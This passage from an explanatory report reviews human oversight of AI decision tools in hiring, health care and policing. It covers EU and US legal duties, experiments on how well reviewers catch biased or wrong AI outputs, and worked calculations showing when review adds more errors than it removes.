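| Override a score | Whether this applicant is better than the score suggests | No, the recruiter can read the CV |
| Stop using the tool | Whether it makes too many errors, or more for one group | Yes, unless the employer keeps its own records |

The recruiter can override a score without the developer's help, but only for applicants whose CVs they read. If they open only the CVs that the tool recommends, they can reject a weak candidate it scored too high, but they won't see a good candidate it scored too low. The employer could deal with this by having the recruiter read a random sample of the rejected CVs each month, without seeing their scores.

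The employer could also look for the pattern itself. If the tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, the employer needs about 290 applicants of each sex to detect the gap, by the formula applied earlier to a diagnostic tool. If half the applicants are women, it will have enough after seven months, slightly longer than the minimum period for keeping logs. For the same gap between the majority and an ethnic minority who made up a tenth of applicants, the employer would need about 17 months of records. The developer could detect either gap much sooner if it had data from all its customers.

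To check for ethnic bias, the employer also needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. Regulation 2026/1744 allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do, but it does not require them to check for bias. It also forbids them to pass the data to anyone else, so small employers could not pool their applicants' records, though they might be able to share anonymous totals.

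### Data protection law and the American health rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In most of those cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. safeaipro's *AI human oversight* therefore slightly overstates the rule when it takes the GDPR to mean that a person must review any automated refusal of a loan, job offer or public benefit.

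This right is narrower than the AI Act's rules because it sets few requirements for how competent the human has to be, but it can still apply when a person is added at the end of the process. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An employer whose recruiter approves every score without reading the CVs could face a similar argument.

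In the United States, a federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use in patient care. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. These duties have applied since May 2025, and in 2026 the federal health technology office still cited the rule as a reason for ending model cards.

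The American rule puts the duty on the hospital, which may not know a tool's inputs, especially once vendors no longer have to supply model cards. Looking for sensitive inputs would also miss some serious biases. The algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for illness did not use race as an input, so a hospital could have made every reasonable effort to identify tools with sensitive inputs and still have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the hospital's use of the algorithm, but someone would first have to discover the bias.

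## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The AI Act will impose much the same oversight duties on recruiters, doctors and border guards, but the people studied so far had very different chances of catching an AI's mistakes. The table compares ten groups of these people. "Own information" means anything a person could check the AI's output against, and a question mark means the researchers did not examine the point. The table leaves out the AI Act because its oversight duties do not apply yet.

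| People | Own information | Outcome feedback | Time | Authority | Reason to disagree | Many cases | Corrected single cases | Detected the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers shown skewed training faces | Could read the faces | Some saw results | ? | Nothing to decide | Visible skew | Yes | Not tested | Mostly not |
| Clinicians with a biased model | Symptoms and tests | No | ? | Yes | Heat maps, for half | No | Too seldom | Not tested |
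| Volunteers choosing job candidates (two experiments) | Candidates' profiles | No | Four minutes a job in one | Yes | Little | 20 pairs in one | Seldom | 8 of 294 |
| HR and bank professionals | Same grades as the AI | No | ? | Yes | A warning | 12 pairs | Not the bias | Already told |
| Danish recruiters | CVs | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | 100 names a job | Partly | No sign of it |
| Physicians with flawed chatbot advice | Medical training | ? | 75 minutes for six cases | Yes | Planted errors | No | Partly | Not tested |
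| Child-protection hotline workers | Allegations and correct records | Almost none | ? | Yes | Yes | One at a time | Yes, if too low | No |
| Bail judges | Details of the case | Only after release | ? | Yes | Yes | One at a time | One judge in ten | Not tested |
| Police checking face matches | Only after investigating | Rarely | ? | Yes | Rarely at first | One at a time | Often, with serious misses | No |
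| Twitter users | Knew who was in the picture | Immediate | No limit | No | Yes | Yes, pooled | By workaround | Yes |

Hotline workers corrected many wrong scores without finding the fault that caused them. Twitter users found a bias in the software but had no power to change it. Correcting individual cases and detecting a pattern of bias therefore seem to require different things.

Independent information helped the hotline workers, but it was not enough for most of the bail judges or for the clinicians in the Michigan trial. Seeing many cases was not enough to reveal a pattern to the volunteers who judged 20 pairs of job candidates. The Twitter users were already looking for a bias and could choose what to change in each test.

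The column for time is mostly question marks, so these cases provide little evidence about workload.

Because the ten groups did different tasks, comparing them can't show which condition made the difference. To find out, researchers have to specify clearly what a reviewer needs and run experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do this if and only if they meet four conditions:

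1. Causal power: they can change the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: they know enough about the risk and how to reduce it.
3. Self-control: they can choose an action and carry it out.
4. Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power. Someone watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may lose self-control because the job is so dull that their mind wanders. The loan officers who avoided explanations in Chan's experiment had the power to approve both borrowers and could have learned about the discrimination with one click, so they lacked the fourth condition.

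Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility. On their account, a caseworker who could not have known that a score was wrong is not responsible for failing to correct it. This supports Green's complaint that the blame falls on front-line staff.

Some workplace rules affect several conditions at once. Having to justify an override may make a reviewer more attentive, but it may also discourage them from reporting an error they can't easily explain. A recruiter whose job is to find the best candidates has conflicting duties if the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper.

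The framework is better for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. "Enough" knowledge means enough to do the job, so it may be hard to tell whether a reviewer has it without testing them. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing a university admissions tool. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, which makes measurement more important.

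### Sensitivity, response bias and the cost of false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes measuring reviewers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory assumes that every output makes a reviewer more or less suspicious, and that the reviewer overrides it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the suspicion separates wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is where the reviewer sets the threshold. A reviewer with a low threshold catches more errors than one with a high threshold but also overturns more correct outputs, even if both are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

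Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 10% of the correct decisions.

| | AI wrong (50) | AI right (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 30 errors corrected | 95 errors introduced |
| Reviewer accepts | 20 errors missed | 855 remain correct |

The number of errors rises from 50 to 115. The reviewer seems fairly competent, but correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that a 10% false-alarm rate does more harm than a 60% catch rate does good. Review reduces the number of errors only if the false-alarm rate is below

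0.6 × 50 / 950 ≈ 3.2%

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same catch rate would cut the errors to about 30.

This reviewer could not reach 1% just by being more cautious. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. Here it is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. The table shows what happens if the reviewer raises the threshold and d′ stays the same.

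| Threshold for overriding | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 60% | 10% | 115 |
| Much higher | 24% | 1.2% | 50 |
| The best possible | 12.5% | 0.4% | 47 |

Even with the ideal threshold, the reviewer removes only three errors per 1,000 decisions. To remove more, the reviewer needs either better information, which would raise sensitivity, or a set of cases in which the AI is wrong more often.

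These figures treat all errors as equally bad. If each of the AI's errors did ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduced, a reviewer who caught 60% of the AI's errors would reduce total harm at any false-alarm rate below about 32%. A screening programme, for example, might reasonably accept many unnecessary tests to find one missed cancer.

AI bias also changes the calculation. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 cases come from a majority group, with 30 errors, and 100 come from a minority group, with 20 errors. Suppose also that the reviewer is equally good with both groups.

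| | Majority errors | Minority errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 30 (3.3%) | 20 (20%) | 50 |
| Review of every case | 99 (11%) | 16 (16%) | 115 |
| Review of minority cases only | 30 (3.3%) | 16 (16%) | 46 |

Reviewing everyone narrows the gap between the groups from about 17 percentage points to 5, but mostly by making decisions worse for the majority. An auditor who looked only at the gap would therefore overestimate how much the review helped. Reviewing only minority cases helps the minority just as much and harms nobody else, but the organisation has to know about the pattern already, and the law has to allow it to treat the groups differently.

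Langer and colleagues point out that detecting unfairness also requires a standard of what is unfair. For the discriminatory AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a reviewer who thinks any accurate prediction is fair would count few recommendations as errors, while one who rejects the use of gender would count many. Researchers can't calculate a catch rate until they decide which reviewer is right.

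### Teachers who could see the right mark

An experiment with Greek teachers comes close to isolating the willingness to override. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8 and others saw one that deserved 2, so the mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

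| | Average distance from the right mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Lenient mark | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who left the mark alone would have been 3 points out. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that teachers were out by 22% more on harsh marks when the marks were labelled as coming from an AI. (The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.) The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

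The teachers had the information and authority they needed, yet they often left part of the error in place, whether a person or an AI had made it. This problem was worse when the error was labelled as AI-made. Pupils whose work the AI undervalues would lose most, which could make a bias against one group harder to correct than a bias in its favour.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, and gave these ratings after choosing their marks. The label seemed to matter more to teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain.

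The direction of an AI's errors does not always affect how people follow its advice. Vicente and Matute found no sign of such an effect when people sorted tissue samples. They suggest that their participants, who were not medical experts, may have had no reason to think one kind of error worse than the other.

### Pay, effort and the kind of error

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested incentives and workload separately. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included some errors. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven.

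Half the participants could earn a bonus of 75 pence, on top of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small, or people may already have been trying their best.

Half the participants also had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click "incorrect". In signal detection terms, the extra work raised the threshold for overriding without making people worse at the task overall. An organisation that makes overrides laborious can expect fewer correct and fewer mistaken overrides, and whether it benefits depends on how common each kind is.

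Beck and colleagues found much larger differences between kinds of error.

| What was wrong with the figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% |
| Copied from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Broke the rules for reporting emissions | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but having access to them was not the same as being able to use them. Anyone who tests reviewers with obvious mistakes will therefore overestimate how many subtle mistakes they catch, and a small bias against one group will usually be subtle.

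People with unfavourable views of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Fewer than half the participants answered the questions about their views, and people who distrust AI may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Choosing sceptical reviewers might still help when an AI is often wrong, but if it is right 95% of the time, their extra false alarms could easily cancel the benefit.

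### The evidence people require

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people want before they reach their own conclusion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people puzzles made of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

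Overall accuracy was similar in every group, but people who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present than people who worked alone. They needed even less when the recommendations included explanations and signs of uncertainty. People who used AI to explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those who worked alone, but they took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

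The labels in the face-matching experiments had a similar effect. Investigators who required less evidence could be just as accurate overall, but their mistakes would do less harm to victims of crime and more to people whose faces the software tends to confuse.

Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling when a theme was present, but recommendations shifted their threshold for saying one was present as much as anyone else's. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which slightly overstates the finding, since the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

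### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales.

| Performance of people and AI together | Difference |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
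| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. In one team's experiments, people and AI together identified 90% of bird pictures correctly, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 69% of the time together, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

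Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference on average. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so the discouraging result in the bottom row probably applies more widely now. The analysis does not show whether people made the AI's decisions fairer, because a team can be less accurate overall and still correct more of the errors that affect one group.

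Better opportunities to learn might improve these results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions where people were told whether their answers were right. When people got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference.

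None of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain this result. Feedback also has to be easy to interpret. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians watched fictitious patients recover, got an immediate result every time, and still drew the wrong conclusion. Most of the people in the comparison table got little feedback.

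Evidence from medicine is similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the case passed from one to the other. This seems to conflict somewhat with the advice to form an opinion before looking at the AI's output, although a clinician could form an opinion first and then consider the two together.

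### Which cases to automate, assist or leave to people

If people improve the results only in some cases, an organisation can give them those cases and automate the rest. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how to choose the cases. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, using GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each one was. They could search the web, and they were told the right answer after each judgement.

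The researchers first measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence. If the AI's estimates are accurate, it will be right 80% of the time when it answers "true" to statements it rates 80% likely to be true. If people who see that estimate are right less often, the AI should decide. People did worse than the AI whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. At 50%, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time.

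The researchers then tested several ways of dividing the work with new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, who see one of only three possible estimates | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

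Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than having a person decide every one. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made almost no difference. Those estimates were close to 50%, so they contained little useful information.

Agarwal and colleagues also predicted what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better model from 2026. The best division of statements between people and the AI would leave people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. It would be right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0% because, as in the example of the 50 errors, they would overturn too many correct answers.

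The prediction assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. These figures also understate Sol's accuracy. Of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

Dividing cases this way could work badly for a minority about whom the AI is overconfident, as in the earlier chatbot example. If a hospital automated the diagnoses the AI was confident about, doctors would no longer review the cases where it was confident but wrong about that minority. The hospital should therefore measure how often doctors and the AI are right for each group separately before it decides which cases to automate.

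### What each remedy can reach

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight means changing single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight means reviewing many cases and changing the system or how people use it, and compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. In the paper's example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist reviews each result, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the model's performance. Most of the people in the comparison table did only real-time oversight.

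Training can help people in that layer recognise errors and resist the influence of a recommendation. It seems most promising for errors like those in the emissions tables, where people had the rules in front of them and did not apply them. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their judgment is likely to fail, because telling them that AI can be wrong is not enough. The team is developing a course for teachers based on this principle. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practice with faulty outputs helps. Employers should check whether such practice also increases false alarms, because a course that only makes people more suspicious could increase total errors.

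Confidence signals help people decide where to spend their effort, and they can be simple. In the fact-checking experiment, three levels of confidence worked as well as an exact percentage. But these signals can't reveal errors the AI makes with high confidence. A fairness signal might catch some of those errors. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts users when an output may be unfair, and suggests that they might eventually learn to predict where the system has problems. Someone handling a single case would then know something about the pattern across cases, provided the monitor uses a suitable standard of fairness.

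A second reader can help a great deal or make things worse, depending on the rule for combining the two readers' opinions. For example, two reviewers might each catch 60% of errors and wrongly object to 10% of correct outputs.

| Rule for the 1,000 decisions | AI's errors missed | Errors introduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| Override if either reviewer objects | 8 | 180 | 188 |
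| Override only if both object | 32 | 10 | 42 |

Under the last rule, two reviewers who would each add errors on their own together reduce the AI's 50 errors to about 42. But the calculation assumes that they judge independently. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, there are 115 errors under either rule. Independence is easily lost in face matching, because the second officer usually knows what the first one concluded. Two reviewers with the same blind spot about a minority would also miss the same errors, even if the organisation carefully kept them apart.

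Pooled monitoring can find the patterns that these reviewers miss. It requires records of what the AI recommended, what people did, what happened afterwards and which group each person belonged to. Monitoring comes too late for the people whose cases supply the evidence, and for small groups it may take years. It also depends on measuring the right outcome, since a hospital's records leave out undiagnosed illness.

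Of these remedies, only fixing the model prevents errors from reaching a reviewer. In the example with 20 errors among 100 minority cases, having a person review those cases removed four. Halving the model's error rate for the minority would remove ten, and would introduce no new errors if performance for everyone else stayed the same. The developer has to know about the bias first, so this remedy may depend on hospitals and employers monitoring the model or on complaints from the public.

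A better model also makes it harder for people to improve on its decisions. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who caught 60% of its errors would have to overturn fewer than 0.6% of its correct outputs to fix more errors than they introduced. An organisation that has fixed a bias might therefore do better to have some reviewers audit samples from each group instead of checking every output, particularly after an update.
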